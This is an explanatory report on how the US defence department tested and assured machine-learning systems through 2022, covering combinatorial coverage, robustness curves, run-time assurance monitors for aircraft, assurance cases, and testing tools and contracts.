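Choosing the conditions is a separate problem from choosing the number of trials. Suppose five factors might affect the detector (terrain, light, weather, altitude and type of vehicle) and each has four levels. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations, too many for live flights. But many faults in ordinary software appear whenever two particular settings coincide, whatever the others are. The five factors form ten possible couples, and each couple has 16 pairs of levels, so there are only 160 pairs to cover, such as snow with night or haze with truck. Each test covers ten pairs at once, and 16 well-chosen tests cover all 160:

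| | Dawn | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | clear, 1 km, car | cloud, 3 km, tank | haze, 4 km, truck | rain, 2 km, bus |
| Forest | cloud, 2 km, truck | clear, 4 km, bus | rain, 3 km, car | haze, 1 km, tank |
| Town | haze, 3 km, bus | rain, 1 km, truck | clear, 2 km, tank | cloud, 4 km, car |
| Snow | rain, 4 km, tank | haze, 2 km, car | cloud, 1 km, bus | clear, 3 km, truck |

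Any two levels of different factors, such as rain and 3 km, appear together in exactly one test. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because terrain and light alone make 16 pairs. Engineers call such a plan a covering array, and the number of tests grows slowly as they add factors.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapted the idea to machine learning by applying it to data instead of test plans. The coverage of a data set is the number of pairs it contains divided by the number of possible pairs. They also compared two data sets by calculating what share of the pairs in pictures from a new region was missing from the training data. A result of 0 means the training data included every pair in the new region, and 1 means it included none.

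The test case in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) was a model that spots aircraft in satellite pictures. The team trained it on about 22,000 pictures from Southern California and ran it on about 10,000 from Northern California. They described each picture by 12 measurements of its colours, sorted each measurement into three bands, and paired every band with the label "plane" or "no plane", which makes 72 pairs. The southern pictures covered 60 pairs and the northern pictures 67. Eight of the northern pairs, all with the label "plane", were missing from the south, while only one southern pair was missing from the north.

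The lopsided coverage matched the model's behaviour. A model trained in the south did worse in the north, and *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reported no drop for a model trained in the north and tested in the south. Cody and colleagues then used the missing combinations to choose extra training pictures. The southern model was 93 per cent accurate in the north, against a target of 98. Adding 146 or 157 northern pictures chosen this way, less than 1 per cent of the training set, raised its accuracy to 96 or 97 per cent. Adding the same number at random raised it to 95.

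This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only one pair of regions, coverage had an even chance of giving the right answer by luck, and Cody and colleagues reported a single figure for each method, with no repeated training runs to show how much the figures vary. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), by members of the same group, tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The model did better on test images whose combinations all appeared in its training data than on those with some missing. This supports the mechanism, though handwritten digits are very different from battlefield conditions.

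Coverage does not measure whether the model's outputs are correct. It also counts a pair as covered after one example, so one truck in snow counts as much as a thousand, even though a model learns far more from the thousand. Lanus and Freeman acknowledged this and listed frequency measures as unfinished work. Even if the detector passed all 16 tests in the table, the zero-failure formula would support a claim of only 83 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

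The 16 tests can also miss faults that occur only when three conditions coincide, because they cover only a quarter of the 640 possible triples. None of them puts a vehicle in a forest at night in rain, so a detector that fails only in those conditions would pass. A learned model can also behave unpredictably between tested points, so it may fail on a combination that resembles two it handled correctly.

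Coverage, like a designed experiment, misleads if nobody lists a factor that matters. In 2024 Lanus, Freeman and colleagues tested which factors mattered for one set of satellite pictures of aircraft. They left out one combination at a time, trained a new model without it, and compared its results on pictures with and without that combination. Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and camera tilt affected neither. The method is thorough but requires training a new model for every combination left out, and the answer may differ for another sensor or kind of target.

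### How quickly performance falls

These calculations describe only conditions that the testers have sampled or listed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the department, published advice on how to deal with other conditions. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) wrote in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* that "in many cases" the defence community had not followed the AI community's good practice in evaluating models.

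For ordinary tests, Brown and colleagues recommended a test set varied enough to represent the conditions of use and large enough that chance does not move the score much. Maven already withheld its test data from vendors, but they warned that this protection is easily lost. Once a developer has received the test data, even just to report a score, the evaluator should not use them for a later test. The evaluator can avoid this by sending only unlabelled data and scoring the answers, or by requiring the developer to hand over the model. They also suggested asking developers to predict their score on the unseen data, which takes one extra line in the contract. A developer who predicts 95 per cent and gets 80 has probably overfitted the training data.

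Brown and colleagues' more distinctive advice is to measure how performance declines as inputs get worse. Testers blur the pictures by increasing amounts and plot the score against the amount of blur, which gives a robustness curve. Suppose one detector finds 88 per cent of vehicles in clean video but only 50 per cent after a little blur, while another finds 84 per cent and then 78. Brown and colleagues would choose the second, although the first would win a contest scored only on clean video.

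They recommended reporting results for random and worst-case disturbances separately. Random noise shows what a dirty lens might do. For the worst case, software searches for the small change that does the most damage to that particular model. They wanted this test even where an enemy is unlikely to tamper with the input, because it can reveal a hidden weakness. They also advised testing with changes to the real scene where possible, as well as to the data file, because blurring a picture on a computer is easy but may not resemble flying through haze.

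A similar curve can show what happens when the data come from a new sensor or include a new threat. Testers need to measure how different the new data are, and they may reasonably accept a lower score when the difference is large. The evaluator decides how much lower. Brown and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations, tested no military model and gave no figure for how large a test set should be. A curve also covers only the disturbances that testers thought to apply. Still, unlike a single score, it shows how much warning users will get before the detector becomes useless.

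Olivia Brown told the 2022 workshop that her team had often seen models perform much worse in operation than their test results had indicated. She gave no figures there, but the Air Force had already provided some.

### Results from the field

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program (originally reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in the 13 December news round-up of Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but he found it more worrying that the program "was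 confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

Both figures therefore come from the official himself, but he gave them in speech, as round numbers, and did not define them. "Accurate" could mean recall, precision or the share of pictures classified correctly. The 90 per cent could be the program's average confidence score or its confidence in its wrong answers. Defense One's article does not give the program's name, the date of the test, the number of trials or the type of model. It says the program had performed well under the original conditions but does not give a score. A later Military Times article said the 25 per cent was "in real conditions", which the Defense One article does not say.

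The number of trials matters little here. If the program was right on 5 of 20 attempts, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 10 and 50 per cent. If it was right on 500 of 2,000, the range would be about 23 to 27 per cent. Both ranges are far below 90 per cent, so the program was overconfident if the two figures mean what they appear to mean.

The cause is much less certain. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One called the change "a subtle tweak". Any of the three could have caused the drop, or all of them together. Testing all eight combinations of old or new sensor, old or new angle, and one or several missiles could have separated the effects. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible. The angle is the obvious candidate, although camera tilt made no detectable difference in the satellite pictures that Lanus and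 Freeman described. Those pictures probably covered a much narrower range of angles.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Testers can check this on withheld data, but good calibration in familiar conditions does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Many classifiers calculate confidence by comparing scores among the categories they know, so they can give an unfamiliar picture a high confidence score, and a commander with only that score would have no reason to doubt the result. Measuring how far a new picture lies from everything in the training data might give a more useful warning. Pinelis described a check of this kind, called confidence assessment, at the 2022 workshop.

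Few other results from these years have been published. According to the National Academies, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted more than 680 AI projects in the department as of April 2021, and most were research projects.

The Army reported a more favourable result from Scarlet Dragon, a bombing exercise in October 2021 that used AI to help find targets in satellite images. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps said that it had cut decisions that might have taken as long as five hours to one hour, while also improving accuracy. The time saved is a useful operational measure, and it compares the system with existing practice, as Coppler had in mind. But the article gave no figure for accuracy, and faster decisions are an improvement only if they identify the right targets.

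The largest number came from Strat, who told the workshop that his company's long-endurance aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours for the military in the Middle East since 2016 without a mishap attributed to AI error. If that record is taken at face value, the zero-failure rule implies with 95 per cent confidence that such mishaps happen less than once in about 16,700 hours. But the hours were probably not all flown with the same software, and the number of AI mishaps depends on who assigns the blame. Strat said that some problems occurred when operators did not trust the AI and intervened, for instance during a landing approach. His company blamed the operators for mishaps like these, but they would have counted as system failures in a test of the person and the machine together.

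## How could a learned controller fly before anyone could verify it?

DZYNE claimed 50,000 flight hours without an AI mishap, but that record would prove little by the standards of passenger aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts commercial aviation's limit for the worst failures at one in a billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, an operator would need about three billion hours without such a failure to show that a controller met this limit. Inspecting the code would not help, because a network's parameters determine its behaviour.

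A tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes run-time assurance, a way around this problem. Because nobody can verify the learned controller, engineers make the aircraft's safety depend on simpler parts that they can verify.

### Monitor, backup and switch

An aircraft with run-time assurance needs four things:

- a primary controller, which flies the mission and may be a neural network that nobody has verified
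- a monitor, which reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude many times a second and calculates whether a rescue would still succeed
- a backup controller, which can carry out one or a few simple rescue manoeuvres
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over and when the primary controller gets the aircraft back

The monitor uses only the aircraft's position and, in some designs, the network's latest command, so it does not need to examine how the network arrived at that command. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the danger passes, the network may steer straight back into it, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until the aircraft is well clear.

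### A dive towards the ground

Suppose a learned controller is taking an aircraft down towards flat ground at 100 metres per second. Once the monitor triggers, the backup needs one second to take effect, and it then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 30 m/s² (anyone on board would feel about 4g). The aircraft falls 100 metres during the delay and another 167 while the pull-up stops the descent:

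height lost = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration) = 100 × 1 + 100² ÷ 60 ≈ 267 m

An aircraft at 250 metres in this dive has not crashed, but the backup can no longer save it. The monitor therefore has to act above 267 metres. That trigger height has to rise with speed, because at 200 metres per second the aircraft would lose 867 metres.

It also has to leave a margin, because the three numbers in the formula are estimates. Small errors in them matter:

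| What differs from the simple case | Height lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 m |
| The pull-up is 10 per cent weaker | 285 m |
| The delay is 1.2 seconds | 287 m |
| The network steepens the dive at 10 m/s² during the delay | 307 m |
| All three at once | 360 m |

The learned controller enters the calculation only in the fourth row. Engineers have to predict only the worst it could do in the second before the backup takes over, not what it will do. The aircraft's physical limits bound that worst case.

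To show that this aircraft will not hit the ground, engineers have to verify the monitor (including the switching rule), the backup and the model of the aircraft, here the delay and the strength of the pull-up. Each is small enough to verify with old methods. Reviewers can check the formula by hand, and pilots can fly the pull-up at different weights. When the developers retrain the network, they do not have to repeat this work, which removes one of the worst burdens of testing learned models.

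The model of the aircraft is the weak point. Hobbs and colleagues warned that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee. The monitor also relies on sensors. If the navigation system fails and wrongly reports that the aircraft is upside down, even a backup that works correctly could roll it over and pull it into the ground, so designers add checks on the incoming data.

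The guarantee also covers only the hazard the designers chose. A network that flies in circles still satisfies the ground-collision monitor. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treated run-time assurance as an addition to some confidence in the primary controller, not a replacement for it.

### Pilots had used it since 2014

The F-16 already had such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in autumn 2014 and backed up a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

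The developers of the collision-avoidance system gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots could switch it off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The aircraft in the example above covers 150 metres in that time, so a rescue that starts between 267 and 417 metres would work without annoying the pilot. The 360-metre trigger is within that range, but a less certain model of the aircraft would need a margin too large for it.

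If the monitor keeps triggering too early, the backup flies much of the test and the testers learn little about the neural network.

### From switching to filtering

A full pull-up is a crude correction when an aircraft is only slightly too low. AFRL's researchers were more interested in filters, which change the command as little as safety requires. Suppose a rule lets an aircraft lose no more than a quarter of its remaining height each second, and the network commands a descent of 80 metres per second. At 400 metres the rule allows 100, so the filter passes the command unchanged. At 200 metres it reduces the command to 50, and at 40 metres to 10. The descent slows smoothly and the network keeps control of everything else. The designers must still ensure that the aircraft can slow its descent as fast as the rule requires.

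*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the safety of a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash". Developers would use reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results) to train a neural network to bring an unmanned wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter would keep the two aircraft apart and hold the wingman inside a virtual fence. A switching monitor would back up the filter, and a human safety pilot would back up the monitor.

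Their method examines how each command in the system could do harm: by coming in the wrong situation, not coming when needed, coming too early or late, or lasting too long or too short a time. This finds dangers that a correct formula would not reveal. For example, a pull-up that saves an aircraft from hitting the ground is dangerous if another aircraft is flying just above it.

One aim of the project was to make the first flight of a filtering monitor on a full-size aircraft, so the idea had not yet been flown at that scale by 2022. In an earlier project at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, in 2015, an automatic collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have stepped in, but the project relied on the safety pilot for protection. Its controller also used conventional methods rather than machine learning.

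Researchers later put a filter around a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in simulations reported in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). In September 2024 a filter flew on the real aircraft and completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes those tests, in which a human flew the aircraft rather than a neural network.

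### Taxiing by camera

DARPA worked on the same problem on the ground. Its Assured Autonomy program funded methods for the continual assurance of vehicles with learned components, and the first phase ended after 18 months, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). In the best-documented demonstration, a network estimated the centreline's position from camera images of a runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate.

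The teams, which included Boeing, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley, used a simulation and a small test aircraft. On the aircraft, the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its picture, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA did not report how many runs, false stops or missed obstacles there were, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

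Collins Aerospace also tested the method with a simulated defect in the learned component, and the monitors intervened to keep the system safe, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. A deliberate defect is a better test than a healthy network, which may never trigger the monitors.

Some monitors checked the network's output, for example for estimates that fell outside set limits or contradicted each other. Others checked the state of the aircraft, such as its position on the runway. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists two conflicting goals, keeping the aircraft on the runway and avoiding unnecessary stops. A monitor that stops the aircraft whenever it encounters a shadow keeps it on the runway but causes unnecessary stops, and a stationary aircraft on a busy runway is also a hazard.

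Another team in the program, from the research company HRL Laboratories, addressed the method's weak point, the model of the vehicle. Working with the Army on an off-road vehicle, the team built a monitor that measures how far the vehicle's behaviour departs from the mathematical model behind the safety proofs. If the road is icier than the model assumes, such a monitor can warn that the proof no longer applies. The team calculated which situations would make the network behave badly and confirmed them in simulation before driving the real vehicle around obstacles.

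Sandeep Neema, who managed the program for DARPA, said important work remained before any of these technologies would be eligible for real use. He wanted the next phase to cover more hazards and better handle changes in the environment.

### The Edwards handbook

The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base had started smaller, with a hand-launched drone flown by its emerging technologies team. *Air Force Emerging Technologies team tests UAS* (Intelligence Community News, 2019) dates the flights to 26–28 February 2019. A "watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University sat between the drone's AI computer and its autopilot and checked the commands that passed between them. When the drone approached a virtual border, the watchdog sent it to a safe area, according to Kucinski's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System*. The drone also followed a simulated ground vehicle without human commands.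 Kucinski called the computer's software artificial intelligence, but it may not have been a learned model.

In July 2020 the wing published *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a 54-page handbook. Livermore and Leonard deliberately avoided the terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", but they did not exclude learned systems. They regarded both as tools for creating autonomy and held that their test strategies applied however a system had become autonomous. This approach works well for run-time assurance, because the monitor does not depend on what is inside the controller, but less well for questions about training data, which arise only with learned models.

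The handbook excluded "autonomy at rest", meaning software that does not act in real time in the physical world. It covered a smart bomb, for example, but not a truck detector on an analyst's workstation.

Livermore and Leonard thought carrying out the tests was the hardest part for testers, and recommended four aids. The first was run-time assurance. The second was a mixture of real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, so that a drone could face an enemy that existed only in software. The third was open software interfaces, which would let engineers change the autonomy without rebuilding the aircraft. The fourth was well-understood surrogate aircraft, which could carry new software before its intended aircraft was ready.

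They also pointed out that the Air Force's test centre had always assumed the pilot was properly trained and had tested the machine. When software does the pilot's work, testers need a method closer to how instructors assess a student.

The handbook prescribed no particular practices, and Livermore and Leonard described it as "more of a compass, than a map". But the Defense Department later included the handbook's main recommendation, run-time assurance, among the best practices in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems. By then the department had begun to call itself the Department of War.

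### Seventeen hours in an F-16

All four of the handbook's aids were available on the X-62A, or VISTA. The Test Pilot School used this two-seat F-16 to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program chose it to test software for dogfights (close-range air combat).

The program began in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a final with eight teams, whose software ranged from hand-written rules to controllers learned end to end. In August 2020 the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot, with both flying simulated aircraft. DARPA had planned to test on small-scale aircraft next, but it went straight to a full-size jet, which it said saved a year or more.

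AI agents flew the X-62A in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA's program and an AFRL program on combat beyond visual range shared the 12 tests, and the Air Force did not publish how many each had. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied software for the dogfights.

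The agents flew a real jet within the limits of a real test range, but the opponents and weapons were simulated. The agents had to handle real aerodynamics, with no risk of colliding with an opponent.

Neither announcement gave the number of flight hours. The figure in circulation, more than 17, came from Lockheed Martin, which had helped upgrade the aircraft. Its release, as it appears in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*, refers to a "17-plus hour flight", which implies a single flight. FlightGlobal treated the number as a total, which is far more plausible and works out to about 1.4 hours per flight if it covers all 12.

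The X-62A guards against a learned controller's errors with "safety trips" that date from the late 1990s and check more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. When the aircraft nears a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and give control to a safety pilot on board. The 2022 upgrade did not change the trips. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the moment after a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly improve. He rated every AI test as "low risk", no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

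In their Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues classed the trips as a form of switching run-time assurance. The trips' backup is only partly automatic, because the recovery ends with a person at the controls. An uncrewed aircraft would need a backup that could complete the recovery by itself.

With the trips in place, engineers could replace one program's agent with another's in minutes. An AFRL official said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

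DARPA's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. Neither he nor the Air Force published how large those differences were, how often the trips fired or the safety pilot took over, or how many simulated fights the agents won. The flights show that a learned controller could fly a fighter within protected limits. They provide very little evidence of its reliability, because 17 accident-free hours exclude only an accident rate worse than about one in six hours under the zero-failure rule. Confidence in the flights came from the trips' long record and the safety pilot on board.

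DARPA's program did not pit the software against a human in a real aircraft until September 2023.

### Claim, evidence and doubt

Someone still had to judge whether the monitors, the backup and the test results justified letting the controller fly. An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing. Pinelis's 2021 list included a framework for such cases, which the Institute for Defense Analyses was helping to develop.

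The institute's published roadmap dealt mainly with where the evidence would come from. Porter and colleagues expected that autonomous systems would need more evidence than older ones to satisfy the public, the law and the troops. They proposed that every system record its own data during exercises and missions and send them to the testers, so that its assurance case could grow after it was fielded.

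For the diving aircraft, the top claim might be that it will not hit the ground while the network is flying it over a particular range. The case then breaks this down:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor triggers in time | A proof of the height formula and 10,000 simulated dives | The simulated altimeter had no lag |
| The backup pulls up at 30 m/s² | 40 test pull-ups, all successful | All 40 were with half-full tanks |
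| The network cannot block the backup | They run on separate computers | The computers share a power supply |

The last column is the most useful. Engineers can answer the first doubt by measuring the altimeter's lag in a real dive and adding it to the delay. They can answer the second by flying with full tanks or by limiting the claim to the weights they have flown. The third requires a second power supply. If they can do none of these, an official has to accept the risk openly or refuse permission.

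On their own, 40 successful flights would show only 93 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. They are more convincing here because engineers can use aerodynamics to predict how the pull-up changes with weight and speed, and the flights test that prediction.

A written case can still mislead, especially if only the people who want the approval write down the doubts. According to Cofer in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Collins Aerospace tied its taxiing case more closely to the design with a tool that built the argument on a formal model of the system's architecture.

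### Is this a truck?

Ground-collision avoidance suits a monitor because the danger can be measured without relying on the network. An altimeter and a map give the aircraft's height above the ground, and a short formula uses that height to decide whether to intervene. A monitor can check runway tracking in much the same way. If a network misjudges the centreline, the aircraft soon moves out of position, and the monitor can detect the error by comparing that position with a surveyed map.

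To catch a truck detector's mistake, a monitor would have to determine whether the object in the picture is a truck, which is the detector's own job. The monitor has no surveyed map of enemy trucks to check against. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could identify trucks, they would use it as the detector. Collins Aerospace raised the general form of this problem in its 2020 slides, when it asked whether monitors and backups could always be less complex to verify than the learned component.

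Software can catch some of a detector's mistakes. It can reject a "truck" that is 60 metres long or moving at 900 kilometres an hour, compare a camera's answer with a radar's, and flag pictures that look unlike the training data. But a decoy of the right size passes the first check, and the others have error rates of their own. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. A monitor flags 60 of the mistakes along with 90 of the correct answers. An analyst then has to review 150 objects, and 40 mistakes still get through. Testers would have to estimate those rates from labelled pictures, and the estimates might not hold in snow or with new sensors.

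A truck detector also lacks a backup that is safe in general. Pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft close to the ground, but a detector's backup would either overwhelm the analyst with false alarms by calling everything a truck or miss the convoy by calling nothing one. Holding fire is closer to a safe default for a weapon (the department's directive on autonomous weapons governs how much judgement people must keep), but the monitor still needs a way to recognise when to hold.

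A monitor can still limit the consequences of a wrong label. For instance, it can keep an armed drone inside a fixed area or stop it from releasing a weapon near a mapped hospital. Within the permitted area, though, the monitor could not distinguish a bus that the detector had labelled as a truck from any other approved target.

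## What tools, contracts and staff existed by the end of 2022?

Nobody had a monitor for truck detectors comparable to the one that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, so confidence in a detector had to come mostly from testing. Testing requires software, contracts for outside help, and people who understand both testing and machine learning. The department announced plenty of all three between 2020 and 2022, but some of what it announced did not exist yet. The table sorts the main items by their status on 31 December 2022.

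| Item | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Themis and VORTEX | Run video models on withheld data and score them | In use |
| Armory | Attacks a model with deceptive inputs | In use for research |
| XAI Toolkit | Shows which parts of a picture drove the answer | In use for research |
| Joint Common Foundation | Shared cloud platform for building AI | In use, with its test functions still planned |
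| Air Force chief of AI test | Leads AI testing for the service | In post, with little authority |
| Test purchase agreements | Let government offices order tests from 79 vendors | Contracted, no orders on record |
| MLTE | Ties test results to requirements | Prototype |
| RAPT | Finds hard scenarios for autonomous vehicles | Prototype, on thin evidence |
| Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability | Common software for testing models | Planned |
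| Monitoring of fielded models | Catches drift after fielding | Planned |
| Survey of the Air Force's AI test skills | Shows whom to train or hire | Missing |
| Air Force red team for AI | Attacks models as an enemy would | Missing |

"In use" means that people were already running the tool. A "prototype" is a working version that its developers had not finished or evaluated, and an item is "missing" if reviewers reported in 2023 that the service still lacked it. A gap that reviewers found in 2023 almost certainly existed in 2022, but a tool they found in 2023 may have been only a few months old. The best evidence of what did exist is therefore *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a talk on 11 August 2022 in which Jon Elliott, the CDAO's test chief, separated current tools from those that were still a "vision".

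### A contract with 79 vendors

Pinelis wanted other parts of the department to be able to hire AI testers quickly. A program office that finds a suitable company still needs a contract to pay it, and many promising technologies stall at this stage, which defence officials call the "valley of death". On 11 February 2021 the JAIC invited companies to bid for test work, as Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reported. The JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements by July (Edwards, 2021). The agreements took effect in late January 2022, and the JAIC announced 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses.

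Each of the 79 vendors holds a blanket purchase agreement, which settles the terms in advance. The government commits money only when an office that wants a detector tested places an order under the agreement. The solicitation allowed about $249 million of orders over five years, and the JAIC set a limit of up to $15 million for each agreement. The vendors could not all receive $15 million, because they share the $249 million ceiling, which averages about $3.2 million each, and none of them is guaranteed any orders.

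The trade press sometimes credited a single company with the ceiling that all 79 shared, as in GovConWire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022). HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the record of Scale AI's agreement in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that the government had committed $0 under the agreement. An official last modified that record in April 2025, more than three years after the agreement began. HigherGov's page for the whole set of agreements, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, also shows $0, about 65 per cent of the way through the ordering period.

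The safest reading of these zeros is that there is no public record of an order by the end of 2022. Officials may still have placed one and filed it under another number or kept it out of public data. The page for the whole set lists no vendors and gives the ceiling as $15 million, so it is plainly incomplete. Scale AI's record is more detailed but covers only one vendor. Officials extended the ordering period by a year, to January 2027, so somebody apparently still expected to use the agreements.

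A lack of orders would not be surprising, because by early 2021 the JAIC had shifted from building its own AI products to trying to prepare the rest of the department to use AI. Orders therefore had to come from offices that had a model to test, money to test it and some idea what to ask for. The CDAO later published a one-page ordering guide that offered expert help with requirements and market research. It lists most of the services Pinelis had outlined in 2021 but omits simulation, adversarial testing and testing for emergent behaviour, which appears only when parts of a system interact. These services may have been left out just for lack of space, but program offices would probably find them the hardest to provide for themselves.

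By October 2021, the department had committed about $8.1 million to six vendors under the JAIC's contracts for AI staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2022 report on weapon systems from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The vendors could supply 16 kinds of specialist, including operational test engineers, but GAO did not report how much of the money was for these engineers.

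### Four working tools

In October 2021 Pinelis said the JAIC and the Test Resource Management Center were developing a "T&E Factory", a collection of software for testing models. Ten months later, Elliott presented four tools as the factory's current capability.

Two of the tools are test harnesses. MORSE Corp, a contractor, built Themis, which testers had used on models that find objects in drone video or trace their outlines. Each vendor packs its model and the software it needs into a container, so that it runs the same way on different computers. Themis sends the model video frames and receives its outputs without access to its inner workings, so it can test models from rival companies that won't reveal how they work. But this gives testers little help in working out why a model failed.

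The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the second harness, VORTEX, which supported testing in several of the department's drone video programs. Testers could add their own steps to a run, such as darkening the frames by increasing amounts to plot the kind of robustness curve that Brown and colleagues recommended. Other programs could get VORTEX from the department's shared software libraries.

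The third tool, Armory, came from DARPA's program on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The program's teams, which included IBM, MITRE, Google Research and the University of Chicago, developed ways to fool models as well as defences against them, and Armory puts both on one platform. Suppose an enemy paints patterns on trucks to hide them from a detector. A tester would run the detector with and without a defence, on clean video and on video with the patterns. The results might look like this:

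| Vehicles found, out of 100 | Clean video | Patterned vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 80 | 25 |
| Detector with defence | 74 | 60 |

With the defence, the detector misses six more vehicles on clean video but finds 35 more under attack. The defence is worth using if more than about one vehicle in seven carries a pattern, since 35 × 1/7 roughly equals 6 × 6/7. Testers could not have worked this out from the detector's ordinary score. The result covers only the attacks in Armory's collection, and an enemy who knows the defence may find a way around it.

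The fourth tool, the XAI Toolkit, came from another DARPA program and produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. One way to make a map is to cover each part of the picture in turn and measure how much the model's score falls. If the score for "truck" drops sharply when the tester covers the road but not when she covers the truck, the model has learned to rely on the road instead of the truck.

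The table lists Armory and the XAI Toolkit as research tools because Elliott did not mention a test of a military model with either. He said the factory focused on scanning models for cyber weaknesses, checking data sets for bias and analysing labels, but he showed no tool built mainly for any of these. Monitoring models after fielding was a new project, and it was still unclear how to instrument a fielded system and when to step in.

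Elliott also reused Pinelis's 2021 slide, on which the spread of AI testing across the department was still two years away. He ended by asking his audience how AI programs were testing, which metrics they should use, and whether the CDAO's tools were useful to them. The first question suggests that the office did not have a clear view of testing in the department.

### The Joint Common Foundation

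The JAIC wanted these tools to work on the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud service where teams across the department could find shared data and the tools to build, test and deploy models. GAO reported that the service first became operational in March 2021 and had 100 users and seven projects by July, but gave no later figures. Those seven projects were about 1 per cent of the 685 in the department's AI inventory.

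Developers were using the platform, but it did not yet include AI test processes. The JAIC told GAO that it would "eventually" add them and that the final set of features was still changing. Meanwhile, the Army's AI Integration Center was developing its own platform, Coeus. Services that already had their own tools had less reason to move to the shared platform, and each separate platform made it harder to run the same test everywhere.

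### JATIC at the end of 2022

In August 2022, Elliott used the name "Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability", or JATIC, both for a vision of interoperable test software and as a heading for resources the office already had or was developing, such as the harnesses, the purchase agreements and the factory. By November, the name meant a new suite of software that companies would build.

On 21 November 2022 the CDAO asked companies to propose prototypes for JATIC, its new program for test and evaluation software, to be developed during fiscal 2023. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* reproduces the terms. Companies had until 3 January 2023 to respond, so the CDAO was still accepting proposals at the end of 2022. JATIC had funding by then but had released no software of its own.

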